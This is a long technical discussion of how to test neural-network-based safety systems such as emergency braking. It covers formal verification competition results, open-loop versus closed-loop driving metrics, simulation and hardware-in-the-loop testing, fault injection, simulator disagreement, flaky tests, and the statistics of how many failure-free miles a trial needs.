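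In the 2026 competition, each tool had 116 seconds per problem. The two best tools must have solved all 186, judging by the totals that Ladner and colleagues published minus those tools' results on the other problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, took 1.5 to 2.4 seconds on each of the first 14.

The main track contained 3,373 problems in 24 groups. A tool solves a problem if it either proves the property or finds a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Nearly a third of the problems came from one group of small text classifiers, all of which it solved; without that group its share is 91%. The results vary a great deal by type of network:

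| Networks | Input values | Problems | Solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| VGG-16, a large image classifier | 150,528 | 18 | 100% |
| Simplified YOLO object detector | 8,112 | 72 | 92% |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 2,700 to 12,288 | 45 | 80% |
| Small vision transformers | 3,072 | 200 | 62% |

VGG-16 has 138 million parameters, so a network's size alone no longer rules out verification, although some of the VGG-16 problems allow only a single pixel to change. The object detector's task is closer to emergency braking. Its property requires that at least one rectangle still identify the same object, with a sufficient score, under every permitted change. The α,β-CROWN team itself proposed this detector for the competition. It is a simplified YOLO with a much smaller core than the original, and it reads images of 52 by 52 pixels, while SMIRK's camera delivers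 over 130 times as many values per image.

α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples and no proofs for the traffic-sign networks from Timisoara, one of which was 96% accurate on German signs. The problems used nine chosen images, each with five limits on the change allowed: 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15 colour steps. At least 18 of the counterexamples must involve changes of five steps or fewer, because only 18 problems had wider limits. Accuracy on ordinary images is therefore a poor guide to robustness against calculated changes.

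Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues list two such networks, tested on small photographs in ten categories. The first, trained to withstand changes of 2 colour steps, classifies 83.5% of ordinary images correctly, and a verifier can prove that the answer is both correct and stable for 66.0%. For the second, trained for 8 steps, the figures are 57.2% and 35.5%. No car maker would accept a detector that is wrong on 43% of ordinary images, even with such a guarantee.

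### How far to trust a proof

Verification tools contain bugs too. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave incorrect results or failed to supply a valid counterexample, and the winner did so once. The organisers can refute a false proof only if some other tool finds a counterexample. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, while the winner proved 123. ACT ranked tenth overall and made ten errors elsewhere, but it received full marks here because no tool found a counterexample. A long-term aim of the competition is to have tools output proofs that another program can check.

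A proof also applies to an idealised calculation, which can differ from the one the device performs. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) found counterexamples that broke a property on one machine but not on another, because the machines rounded differently. Quantisation changes the numbers far more than these rounding differences do, so a team that proves a property of the 32-bit network but installs an 8-bit version has to prove it again for the 8-bit version.

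The most serious limit is how little the properties cover. For image networks, most state only that the answer for one photograph stays the same when each pixel changes slightly. Replacing a dark coat of brightness 30 with a pale one of 200 changes those pixels by 170 steps, far outside a limit of 2 or 8. A child, a wheelchair user or a person carrying a mattress also differs in shape from the photographed adult. The proof therefore covers only images almost identical to the tested ones. If the network misses the person in the original photograph, a proof of stability shows only that it also misses them in the slightly changed versions.

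One group of competition problems, intended for indoor robots, uses camera movements instead of pixel changes. The winner solved 99 of the 100 problems, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, while a working robot moves its camera by metres.

Nobody can describe "all images that contain a pedestrian" as ranges of pixel values. ACAS Xu avoids this difficulty because its five inputs are physical quantities, so an engineer can describe every encounter of a certain kind as ranges of distances, angles and speeds. A partial solution for image networks is to put a second network in front that generates images from a few meaningful numbers. In one group of competition problems, such a network draws the view of a vehicle ahead from its distance and four numbers that vary the scene, and the verification tool has to prove that the estimated distance stays close to the true one.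 α,β-CROWN solved 20 of these 21 problems. The guarantee covers only images the generator can produce, so a pedestrian it cannot draw remains untested.

Formal verification is therefore most useful for small networks with few, well-understood inputs, such as a controller that converts distance and closing speed into brake pressure. For the camera network that supplies the distance, it can show that the output stays stable under sensor noise, but it cannot replace a varied test set.

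### Do good model scores mean good driving?

These tests examine single answers. Tests on recorded data are called open-loop. In a closed-loop test, the network's output moves the vehicle and so changes what the network sees next. The steering networks that passed on recorded images but failed in simulation were an early sign that the two kinds of test can give different results. Recent work on end-to-end driving, where one network turns camera images directly into a planned path, allows a more detailed comparison.

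The traditional open-loop measure is the distance between the planned path and the one a human driver took. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared this path error with published results from Bench2Drive, a simulator benchmark of 220 short routes. Of seven driving networks, the one with the smallest path error had the second-worst driving score, 37.7 out of 100. The network with the best score, 65.9, had only the fourth-smallest path error. Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.36, but the seven pairs of figures in their paper give −0.14. With only seven networks, neither value is distinguishable from zero.

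In an earlier experiment, a simple network achieved leading open-loop results using only the car's own speed and acceleration. It had no camera, so it could not detect pedestrians. In most recorded driving, the driver continues as before, so a network that predicts this will match the human path nearly all the time.

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives structural reasons for the mismatch. An open-loop test covers only situations that a competent human driver got into, penalises safe paths that differ from the recorded one, and doesn't show how other road users would react to the network's choices. Closed-loop results depend on the simulator and on the controller that turns a path into steering and braking. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds that open-loop tests cannot show whether a network recovers from its own mistakes.

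### Better open-loop scores and their limits

A newer open-loop benchmark, NAVSIM, checks the planned path for danger instead of only comparing it with the human one. Its score for a four-second path is

NC × DAC × (5 × TTC + 2 × C + 5 × EP) / 12

where NC stands for causing no collision, DAC for staying on the drivable area, TTC for keeping enough time to collision, C for comfort and EP for progress along the route. A path with full marks except for a progress of 0.8 scores (5 + 2 + 4)/12 = 0.92. One that causes a collision with a pedestrian scores zero, however smooth it is.

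For the eight networks with complete results, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between this score and the closed-loop driving score. Path error had a far weaker correlation, but even this score ranked some networks differently from the simulator. SafeDrive had the best collision record in the open-loop test and ranked third there, but it ranked fifth in the simulator. Wang and colleagues attribute its drop to penalties for driving too slowly. This explanation is doubtful because, by their own account, the scoring rules behind these results count slow driving separately.

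Among the individual parts of the score, progress correlated with closed-loop driving at 0.83, but freedom from collisions, surprisingly, only at 0.45. One reason is that all eight networks scored between 97.8 and 99.5 for collisions, so they barely differed. Another is that the driving score measures more than safety. It multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian and, under the older rules, 0.7 for driving too slowly. A car penalised twice for driving too slowly gets 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so it ranks below a car that completed the same share of the route but hit one pedestrian. The low correlation therefore does not show that open-loop collision checks fail to predict collisions.

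*iPad* (2025) avoids differences between designs by testing 20 saved training stages of each of two versions of one driving network. Progress again correlated positively with closed-loop driving performance, while the two open-loop measures of collision risk correlated negatively with it. The suggested cause is that recorded traffic does not react. If the planned path enters a gap, the recorded car behind drives into it, whereas a real driver would slow down. Comfort also correlated negatively with closed-loop performance, probably because the simulated hazards require hard braking. Any score that rewards smoothness could therefore be misleading when testing emergency braking.

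Wang and colleagues cite a Waymo study in which open-loop error predicted closed-loop failure rates, but only among networks that shared a design and were trained with increasing amounts of data and computing power. A manufacturer might therefore use open-loop scores to screen successive versions of one network, but it needs closed-loop tests to compare different suppliers' designs. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* recommends at least one test of each kind.

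The mechanism also applies to robots that learn by copying human demonstrations. Suppose a robot arm takes 100 steps to pick up a part, and at each step has a 1% chance of drifting into a position that no demonstration showed. In an open-loop test of single steps, the arm would score 99% whether or not it can recover from drifting. But an arm that cannot recover would complete only about 37% of its attempts (0.99¹⁰⁰), while one that recovers from most deviations could complete nearly all of them.

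Recorded footage is a better test for emergency braking than for steering or grasping. Until the brakes engage, the human driver controls the car, so the detector's output does not affect the next image, and the footage can fairly test whether the detector notices a person in time. Once the car brakes, its nose dips, the view changes and the driver behind reacts. If the detector loses the person at that moment, the brakes may release. Footage from drives without emergency braking does not include the images the detector would receive during braking.

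## Simulation and hardware-in-the-loop tests

A simulator can supply the images a camera would receive during an emergency stop, because it calculates each new image from the position the car has reached. Nobody gets hurt if the car fails to brake. The level of a simulation depends on how much of the system is real:

| Level | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Fully virtual | Driving software | Chip, sensors, car and road |
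| Hardware-in-the-loop | Software and some hardware, such as the chip or camera | The rest of the car and the road |
| System-in-the-loop | The complete car | The scene around it |

Myllyaho and colleagues describe a hardware-in-the-loop test in which a physical steering wheel turned in response to a traffic simulator. In a system-in-the-loop test, a drone hovered in a laboratory while following a virtual cow, and the simulator copied the drone's movements into the virtual scene.

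Testing on real hardware can reveal whether a network responds too slowly. In a fully virtual test, the simulator can pause until the network has processed an image, so a slow network never misses a deadline. With a real chip in the loop, the simulated car keeps moving while the network calculates. Engineers can send the images straight to the chip, which leaves the lens untested, or show them to the camera on a screen, which can't reproduce the glare of a low sun.

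The abbreviation "SIL" is ambiguous. Myllyaho and colleagues use it for system-in-the-loop simulation, but many engineers use it for software-in-the-loop, where the program runs against a simulated machine. In IEC 61508 it means safety integrity level. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) expands it both as software-in-the-loop and as simulation-in-the-loop. A supplier who reports a passed "SIL test" may therefore have run a program on an office computer or tested a complete machine.

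### From a written scenario to a verdict

A scenario might begin as one sentence, such as "A person steps off the kerb 25 metres ahead of the car and crosses its lane." Testers then choose parameters and their ranges, such as a car speed of 30 to 70 km/h, a crossing time of 1 to 5 seconds, and light from 1 lux (a poorly lit street) to 10,000 lux (an overcast day). They pick one value from each range to make a concrete test.

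In a test set to 50 km/h, 3 seconds and 5 lux, suppose the network needs half a second to find the person in the simulated images, after which the car brakes at 7 m/s². The car travels 6.9 metres before braking and 13.8 metres while braking, so it stops 4.3 metres short of the person. The time to collision is 1.8 seconds when the person steps out and never falls below 1.1 seconds.

Whether a test passes depends on a limit set in advance. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues, 2020) counts a near miss if the distance falls to 1 metre or the time to collision falls to 0.5 seconds, so this test passes. The two limits nearly coincide here, because a car that brakes at a constant rate a and stops a distance d short has a minimum time to collision of √(2d/a), which is 0.53 seconds when d is 1 metre.

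Such limits can be crude. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) required 2.5 metres between the centres of the car and the pedestrian. The car's front bumper was 2.1 metres from its centre and its side 0.95 metres. At a distance of 2.4 metres, the test therefore fails whether the pedestrian is 0.3 metres in front of the bumper or almost 1.5 metres from the door.

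In the example, the car starts at 60 km/h and reaches the person's path after 1.9 seconds, still moving at 24 km/h. A person who needs 3 seconds to cross gets hit, but one who runs across in 1.5 seconds has already left the lane. Testers therefore can't assume that a faster pedestrian is always harder to avoid.

Testing every combination of ten values for each of ten parameters would take ten billion tests. Testers can instead use Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads a small number of tests evenly across each parameter's range. For 20 tests, it divides each range into 20 equal slices and takes one value from each, so the speeds in the example would include one from each 2 km/h step between 30 and 70 km/h.

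### Searching for the smallest safety margin

Most sampled tests are harmless. When Fremont and colleagues simulated 1,294 versions of a scenario in which a pedestrian hesitates in the road, only 2% broke their distance rule. Search-based testing uses the results so far to choose the next tests. A common method is a genetic algorithm, which keeps the tests with the smallest safety margins, combines their parameters and changes some of them slightly. Here is how it might proceed in the example, with a crossing time of 3 seconds throughout:

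| Test | Speed | Light | Time to detect | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 km/h | Daylight | 0.1 s | Stops 19.2 m short |
| B | 50 km/h | 5 lux | 0.5 s | Stops 4.3 m short |
| C | 60 km/h | Daylight | 0.1 s | Stops 3.5 m short |
| D: speed from C, light from B | 60 km/h | 5 lux | 0.5 s | Hits the person at 24 km/h |
| E: D with a small change | 55 km/h | 5 lux | 0.5 s | Stops 0.7 m short |

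The algorithm drops A and combines B and C, which produces a collision that neither B nor C had produced. The small change in E then shows that the car starts to fail at some speed between 55 and 60 km/h.

Distance alone can't rank collisions, because it is zero in all of them. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) therefore searches for tests with both a small distance and a high speed. It uses the NSGA-II algorithm, which favours tests that no other test beats on every measure.

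A search also finds collisions that no car could avoid, such as a person stepping out 5 metres ahead of a car at 50 km/h. Testers can exclude these by restricting the ranges, or by checking whether a car that braked immediately would have stopped in time.

Sorokin and colleagues' tests of a pedestrian braking scenario show that the number of failures a search finds can be misleading. The tests used a simple simulator, which gives the driving software the exact positions of all objects, and CARLA, a detailed open-source simulator that also models the sensors. One method, called a surrogate, predicts a test's score and runs CARLA only when the prediction is uncertain. Another, SimFusion, predicts whether the two simulators will agree and uses the simple one if so. The table gives averages for six searches of three hours each. CARLA confirmed all the failures, and the last column shows how many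 of the groups of similar failures each method found.

| Method | Tests | Confirmed failures | Groups of failures found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulator only | 663 | 17 | 23% |
| CARLA only | 360 | 76 | 60% |
| Surrogate | 310 | 164 | 11% |
| SimFusion | 410 | 247 | 94% |

The surrogate found twice as many failures as CARLA alone, but most were variations on a few problems. SimFusion found the most failures and the widest variety, although it also missed some. When the researchers reran a sample of scenarios in CARLA that had passed in the simple simulator, 20% failed. Because the search is designed to find failures, the 60% failure rate in SimFusion's tests does not estimate how often the software would fail on the road.

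### Injecting faults into a moving car

Fault injection at system level means causing a fault, such as a flipped bit, a frozen camera image or a lost message, during a simulated drive and checking whether the car still stops. In the 50 km/h example, a camera freeze of 0.4 seconds has no effect if it happens a few seconds before the person steps out. If it starts just as the person steps out, it causes a collision, and even a freeze of 0.3 seconds uses up 4.2 of the 4.3 metres to spare.

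Random fault injection is inefficient. If a fault matters only within half a second of a ten-minute drive, about one random fault in 1,200 occurs at the right time. DriveFI, a tool that Jha and colleagues published in 2019, instead used a Bayesian network to predict which faults would leave the car too little room to stop. The network models how quantities such as speed, distance and braking depend on each other. In tests on driving software from NVIDIA and Baidu, DriveFI found 561 safety-critical faults in less than four hours, while several weeks of random injection found none.

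This yield shows that the selection works, but not how dangerous the cars were. To estimate that, an engineer would also need to know how often each fault occurs naturally and how often it coincides with a dangerous situation. Selecting faults with a model can miss faults whose effects the model doesn't capture, so some random injection is still useful.

Hardware-in-the-loop tests extend the method to physical faults, such as a loose camera cable. Myllyaho and colleagues add that these tests make it easier to observe faults that arise only from the combination of hardware and software. For example, a chip that slows when it overheats might impair braking only if the software also queues old images.

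### The same tests in two simulators

All these results depend on the simulator. Borg and colleagues tested this with PeVi, an industrial system that warns drivers about pedestrians but doesn't brake. They built the same scene, a straight road with one person crossing, in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. A search in each produced 400 tests, all collisions or near misses. They called a test unsafe if PeVi also failed to detect the person. They then ran each set of tests in the other simulator.

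| Tests found in | Unsafe there | Still unsafe in the other | Safe there | Still safe in the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreScan | 229 | 78 (34%) | 171 | 133 (78%) |
| Pro-SiVIC | 236 | 212 (90%) | 164 | 164 (100%) |

The verdicts matched in 94% of the tests from Pro-SiVIC but only 53% of those from PreScan. Of the 151 PreScan tests that stopped being unsafe, 106 changed because the car and the person no longer came close to each other. In the other 45, PeVi detected a person it had missed before.

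The apparent causes of failure also differed between the simulators. Failures in PreScan mostly involved cars travelling faster than 68 km/h, whereas those in Pro-SiVIC depended mainly on the pedestrian's direction and speed. An engineer with only one simulator would probably have tried to fix the wrong problem, or only part of the right one. In both simulators, PeVi failed in every test with a car speed of 72 km/h or more.

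The search may have caused some of the disagreement. It selects tests in which the car and the person reach the same place at the same time in one simulator, and a small difference in acceleration is enough to separate them in the other. The simulators would probably agree more often on randomly chosen tests, but mainly because most of those tests are harmless in both.

Such harmless tests inflated agreement in Sorokin and colleagues' study. Across 592 scenarios, their simple and detailed simulators agreed on 78.5% for one driving system and 62.3% for another, but for each system only 1.7% of the scenarios failed in both simulators. Of the scenarios that failed in at least one simulator, only about 7% failed in both for the first system and 4% for the second, so a tester can learn little from the overall agreement about whether a failure is real.

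It is less clear which kind of error the simple simulator made more often. Sorokin and colleagues write that it mostly missed failures that the detailed one found, but the precision and recall they report imply that it more often produced failures the detailed one didn't confirm.

Borg and colleagues recommend using several simulators. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) tried this for lane keeping and prioritized failures that two simulators agreed on. The combination predicted failures on a digital twin, a simulated copy of a particular machine, better than either simulator alone. But the digital twin is also a simulation, so this doesn't show that the combination predicts failures in a physical car.

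### From the simulator to a physical vehicle

Fremont and colleagues compared simulated tests with tests of a real car. They scanned part of a test site in California, built a virtual copy of it and simulated a car turning right while a pedestrian hesitated in the road. They then repeated seven of the simulated tests at the site, using a Lincoln sedan running Baidu's Apollo driving software and a pedestrian dummy on a motor-driven platform.

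Five of the eight track runs based on tests that had failed in simulation were unsafe (62.5%), including one collision. Fourteen of the 15 runs based on tests that had passed in simulation were safe (93.3%). In the other run, the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, measured from the car's centre, compared with 5.85 metres in the simulation. The percentages are rough because the 23 runs repeat only seven tests.

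Simulation was still a good way to choose track tests. Eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half a day for about 25 runs. If 2% of random tests are unsafe on the track, as in the simulation, 25 random runs would reveal 0.5 failures on average. The team found five failures in eight runs chosen using the simulation.

Lambertenghi and colleagues used a small model car in a laboratory to look for the cause of such differences. One of their two driving systems used a single network to turn camera images into steering commands, and the other used a depth sensor, separate planning software and a controller. They tested both at four levels, from fully virtual to fully real. In the mixed-reality tests, the real car received its own sensor data with virtual obstacles added. The table shows the number of failed runs in the more difficult tests.

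| Test | Fully virtual | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality | Reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, obstacles near a bend | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth-sensor system, obstacles near a bend | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

In the fully virtual test, the camera network performed very badly on a course it could drive in reality, and made no errors in a room where the real runs failed every time.

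When the researchers gave the depth-sensor system the exact positions of the obstacles, it completed all eight real runs. Its failures had therefore come from perception, which was easier in the simulator than in reality. The simulated car also moved inaccurately, with a left-turn radius 45% too small, but this mattered less, so a better model of tyres and brakes alone would not have fixed the main problem.

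Several of the differences could be due to chance. If the depth-sensor system really fails half the time, eight runs would produce two or fewer failures about one time in seven, so the test with simulated sensors may have been accurate. Eight runs would produce no failures only once in 256 times, so the fully virtual result was almost certainly too favourable.

Mixed reality was the most accurate method, but it needs the real vehicle, a real room and cameras that track every movement. It also runs no faster than real time, so it can't replace an overnight search through hundreds of virtual tests.

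### When the same test gives different results

A flaky test passes on one run and fails on the next. When Fremont and colleagues ran one test five times on a track, the minimum distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres. Some of this variation came from the equipment, because a person had to start the dummy by hand when a countdown ended.

Simulations also vary between runs with identical settings. Fremont and colleagues simulated four of their track runs five times each, and the car took a slightly different path every time. They measured the largest deviation between two paths on a scale where 1 means a difference of one metre or one second. The average deviation among the simulations was 1.1 to 3.7, compared with 5 to 11 between simulation and track. The simulator was deterministic, so the variation came from Apollo or from the exchange of messages between Apollo and the simulator.

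*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics calculations, image rendering and concurrency, where several processes run at once and may finish in a different order each time, as further causes. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) notes that CARLA doesn't record how many of the requested pedestrians it placed in the scene. A braking test could therefore pass because no pedestrian was there, unless the tester checks separately that one appeared.

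Estimates of how often simulation tests are flaky differ widely. In the experiments in *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022), 1% to 5% of tests were flaky, depending on the definition of failure. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) reports that Osikowicz, Shin and McMinn, in *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments* (2025), found that a third of the driving scenarios in CARLA were potentially flaky.

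The 2022 experiments excluded flaky tests. This makes a dataset cleaner but can remove scenarios in which the car only just stops and a delay of a few hundredths of a second decides the outcome. If a car hits the pedestrian in one run out of five, a single run has an 80% chance of missing the problem, and ten runs still have an 11% chance.

PeVi failed to receive about a fifth of the messages from the Pro-SiVIC simulator, so Borg and colleagues repeated each test 20 times and kept the most frequent result. Keeping the most frequent result is reasonable when the test equipment causes the variation, but if the driving software causes it, this would hide a collision that happens in four of the 20 runs. Testers who don't know the cause should report the share of failed runs and the worst result.

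Flaky results can also mislead a search into building on a scenario that looked dangerous only by chance. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) examined this effect in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* and asked whether machine learning could identify flaky tests with fewer repetitions. Repeating every test ten times would use up most of the speed advantage of simulation.

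### Simulators that are themselves learned

In a conventional simulator, programmers write the rules for light, motion and collisions. A learned simulator is a neural network trained on recorded drives to generate the next images from the previous ones and the car's movements. GAIA-2, which the British company Wayve published in 2025, generates video for several cameras at once and lets the tester choose the weather, the time of day and the positions of other road users.

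Such images can look much more like real footage, which addresses the perception problem that Lambertenghi and colleagues found. But the events they show may still be wrong. Recorded drives contain few emergency stops, so the network has few examples of how the view changes when a car brakes hard. It might show the car stopping sooner than real brakes allow, which would let a dangerous braking system pass the test.

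Learned simulators also reintroduce the oracle problem, which conventional simulators ease by storing every pedestrian's exact position. A video generator may draw a pedestrian half a metre from the requested position or make them fade for several frames. If the braking system then fails to react, someone has to determine whether the system or the video was wrong. A second detector can't settle this, because it may share the weaknesses of the braking system's own detector.

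Image-quality scores can't validate a learned simulator for braking tests. Developers can take a recorded drive that the simulator wasn't trained on, replay its steering and braking in the simulator, and compare the generated video with the real one, but this covers only what the driver did. For emergency stops, they need matched tests like those of Fremont and colleagues, in which a real car brakes for a dummy and the simulator has to reproduce the car's stopping distance and failures.

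### A robot that asked people to touch it

Even an accurate simulation contains only the behaviour its designers thought of. Myllyaho and colleagues describe a service robot for a care home for elderly people. Its developers first tested it in a laboratory, where it had to enter a room, then find, approach and recognise a person. The robot used the words "touch me" to invite people to interact. This caused no trouble in the laboratory, but in later tests people touched the robot anywhere on its body instead of on its screen.

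More accurate physics or better images would not have exposed this misunderstanding. The developers would have had to program a simulated person who misread the prompt, and if they had thought of that, they could have changed the wording. Similarly, a search over speeds, crossing times and light levels will never produce a pedestrian who turns back for a dropped phone unless someone writes that behaviour into a scenario.

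## Real-world trials and the statistics of rare failures

Real-world trials of the complete machine can reveal problems that no simulator contains, because they may include events that no tester thought of, such as a pedestrian turning back for a dropped phone. But dangerous events are rare in ordinary use, which limits what a trial can prove about them.

### Staged tests, supervised trials and unsupervised use

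In a mock environment, testers control the surroundings. For example, they might have a car brake for a dummy on a closed track, or run a robot arm beside a mannequin in a replica work cell. They can repeat a dangerous situation as often as they like, whereas in a real environment they have to wait for it to occur.

Suppose an emergency braking system must miss no more than 1% of the people it should brake for. About 300 emergencies in a row without a miss would support the claim that it meets this limit with 95% confidence. If a driver needs automatic braking once in 50,000 hours, encountering 300 emergencies would take 15 million hours of ordinary driving. Fremont and colleagues completed about 25 track runs in half a day, so a team working at that pace could stage all 300 in 12 half-days. However, every run would use a dummy on the same road surface, so the result would apply only to those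 conditions.

Trials in real traffic also differ in whether a person supervises the car. With an operator ready to take over, the crash count includes only the errors that the operator failed to correct. If the software makes 100 errors per million miles that would each cause a crash, and the operator corrects 95 of them, the trial records five crashes per million miles instead of the 100 that would occur without the operator. To estimate how the car would perform alone, developers have to examine every takeover and judge what would have happened without it.

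Human operators can also fail to prevent crashes. On 6 May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation of Avride, whose automated taxis carry passengers in Dallas through Uber. It cited 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, all with the automated system driving and an operator in the driver's seat. Videos showed the cars changing lanes into other vehicles, failing to slow for stopped traffic and hitting stationary objects that partly blocked the lane. The crashes caused property damage and one alleged minor injury. Only one report mentions an operator trying to intervene, according to KERA News' *Avride under investigation for self-driving taxi crashes* (2026). Avride replied that most of the cars were moving slowly and that other road users had set off many of the events (Carrier Management, 2026).

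In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), Avride later stated that its operators had not prevented some of the crashes because its cars could begin a sideways manoeuvre with too little warning for the operator to correct it. For example, a car that drifts at 1 metre per second towards a van 1 metre away hits it after one second, before an operator with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds has begun to steer back. This explains the crashes during lane changes better than those with stationary objects, which an attentive operator could normally see in advance.

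The crash rate can't be calculated from the 16 crashes because NHTSA estimates the fleet at 200 cars but doesn't state its mileage. If each car had driven 10,000 miles, the rate would be 8 crashes per million miles, and if each had driven 50,000, it would be 1.6. Neither rate would include the crashes that operators prevented.

### How many failure-free miles are enough

Let r be the probability that a car fails in any one mile. It completes one mile without failure with probability 1 − r, and n miles in a row with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. For a very small r, this is almost exactly e^(−rn). Testers who want confidence C that the true rate is below r need a distance that a car with rate r would complete without failure only with probability 1 − C:

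e^(−rn) = 1 − C, so n = −ln(1 − C) / r

To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below a given value, cars must drive a failure-free distance of about three divided by that value, because −ln(0.05) is about 3. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, applied this to the 2013 US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. The required distance is 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover it.

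The 95% figure means that a car exactly as deadly as the average human-driven vehicle would fail this test 95% of the time. It does not mean that a car that passes has a 95% probability of being safer than average. Cars that are safer than average would also often fail. One with half the human death rate would cause 1.5 deaths on average in 275 million miles, so it would have only a 22% chance of passing. Even a car ten times as safe as the average would fail about a quarter of the time.

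Industrial functions limited to 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour need even more testing. Demonstrating that rate takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340 years with a thousand machines running continuously.

### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that the failure rate is constant and that each mile is independent of the others. Cars that share software violate the independence assumption, because several can fail on the same flooded street in one night. If a fault appears only in a storm that occurs every five years, the miles driven between storms provide no information about it.

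The test miles must also match how the car will later be used. Suppose a car causes 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles by day and 3 at night. If a tenth of the test miles are at night, the average is 0.75, well below the rate of 1.09 for human drivers. For owners who drive 40% of their miles at night, the average would be 1.5.

Strictly, the software must stay the same too, because an update can introduce new faults. The hundred cars drive about 1.8 million miles a month. With monthly updates, the failure-free miles on any one version would support only an upper limit of about 164 deaths per 100 million miles, 150 times the human rate. A developer can count miles driven on older versions only by arguing that the update did not make the car more dangerous.

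The figure of 275 million miles applies only if nobody dies during the test. Myllyaho and colleagues omit this condition when they cite it as the distance needed to prove that a car has fewer fatal accidents than human drivers. With one death, the distance rises to 435 million miles, and with two, to 578 million. Testers have to decide in advance how many deaths they will allow, because extending the test after each death gives them several chances to pass.

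Kalra and Paddock also calculated the test distances for cars that do cause deaths. Estimating a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles of driving. Showing that a car with a 20% lower death rate than human drivers is better, with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of success, takes 11 billion miles. If its rate is only 5% lower, the test takes 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock treated the human rate as known and fixed in these calculations, although it fell from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

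They conclude that test driving alone cannot establish the fatality rate of automated cars before the cars go on sale. Their arithmetic is sound, so anyone who disagrees has to replace an assumption or bring in other evidence.

### Counting injuries, crashes or hard braking

Trials that count more frequent events require fewer miles. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, suggested counting crashes, because seat belts and airbags will still prevent many of them from becoming fatal. He read a requirement of about 1 million miles from Kalra and Paddock's graph, but their table gives 1.6 million failure-free miles for reported crashes and 3.9 million for reported injuries.

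This assumes that an automated car's crashes lead to deaths as often as human drivers' crashes do, about once in 174 reported crashes. But an automated car might avoid most minor collisions and still occasionally fail to brake for a pedestrian at high speed. If it had half as many crashes as human drivers but each was three times as likely to kill, it would cause 50% more deaths.

Automated cars appear to have a different mix of crashes from human drivers. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared driverless crashes in the US from 2021 to 2024 with police-reported crashes of human drivers. Crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path made up a much smaller share of the driverless crashes (0.23 to 0.46 times the human share), as did single-vehicle crashes (0.19 to 0.56 times). A language model sorted the crash reports by type and was right in 74% of the cases that Jang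 could check, but the single-vehicle result held after a correction for its errors. These differences could make the average driverless crash either more or less deadly, so the human ratio of deaths to crashes cannot simply be applied to automated cars.

Hard braking is even more frequent, but it is a weaker substitute. A car may rarely brake hard because it anticipates danger well or because it fails to detect people. If an emergency braking system misses a pedestrian completely, it records no hard braking.

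### Adding prior evidence

The formula also ignores what engineers know before the first mile is driven. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a system-safety mailing list by someone who co-wrote a reply to Kalra and Paddock, objects that nobody would develop a vehicle without precautions that justify some confidence in advance. A Bayesian calculation starts from that confidence and updates it with the miles driven.

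In a simplified case, a car is either ten times as safe as human drivers (0.109 deaths per 100 million miles) or twice as dangerous (2.18). Every 100 million miles without a death multiplies the odds that it is the safe kind by e^(2.18 − 0.109), or about 7.9. Engineers who start at even odds need 142 million miles without a death to become 95% sure that the car is safe. If design reviews and track tests have already made them 90% sure, they need 36 million.

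The reduction in test miles depends on whether the 90% initial confidence is justified. That figure means that nine out of ten cars with this much supporting evidence really are safe, and there is no long record of such cars to check it against. The reduction also depends on which alternatives the engineers consider. If the dangerous kind of car is only 10% worse than human drivers, the required distance rises from 36 million miles to 69 million, because a slightly worse car would also usually drive 36 million miles without a death. According to the post, strong claims remain hard to prove and the final confidence depends heavily on the initial one. The approach makes good use of prior evidence, but two experts who disagree before the trial may still disagree after it.

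### Staging the dangerous situations

Testers can also stage only the dangerous moments. Suppose somebody steps out close to the car once per million miles, and the braking system passes 300 staged versions of this event. With 95% confidence, the system fails in at most 1% of such events, or at most once per 100 million miles. Encountering 300 such events on the road would take 300 million miles.

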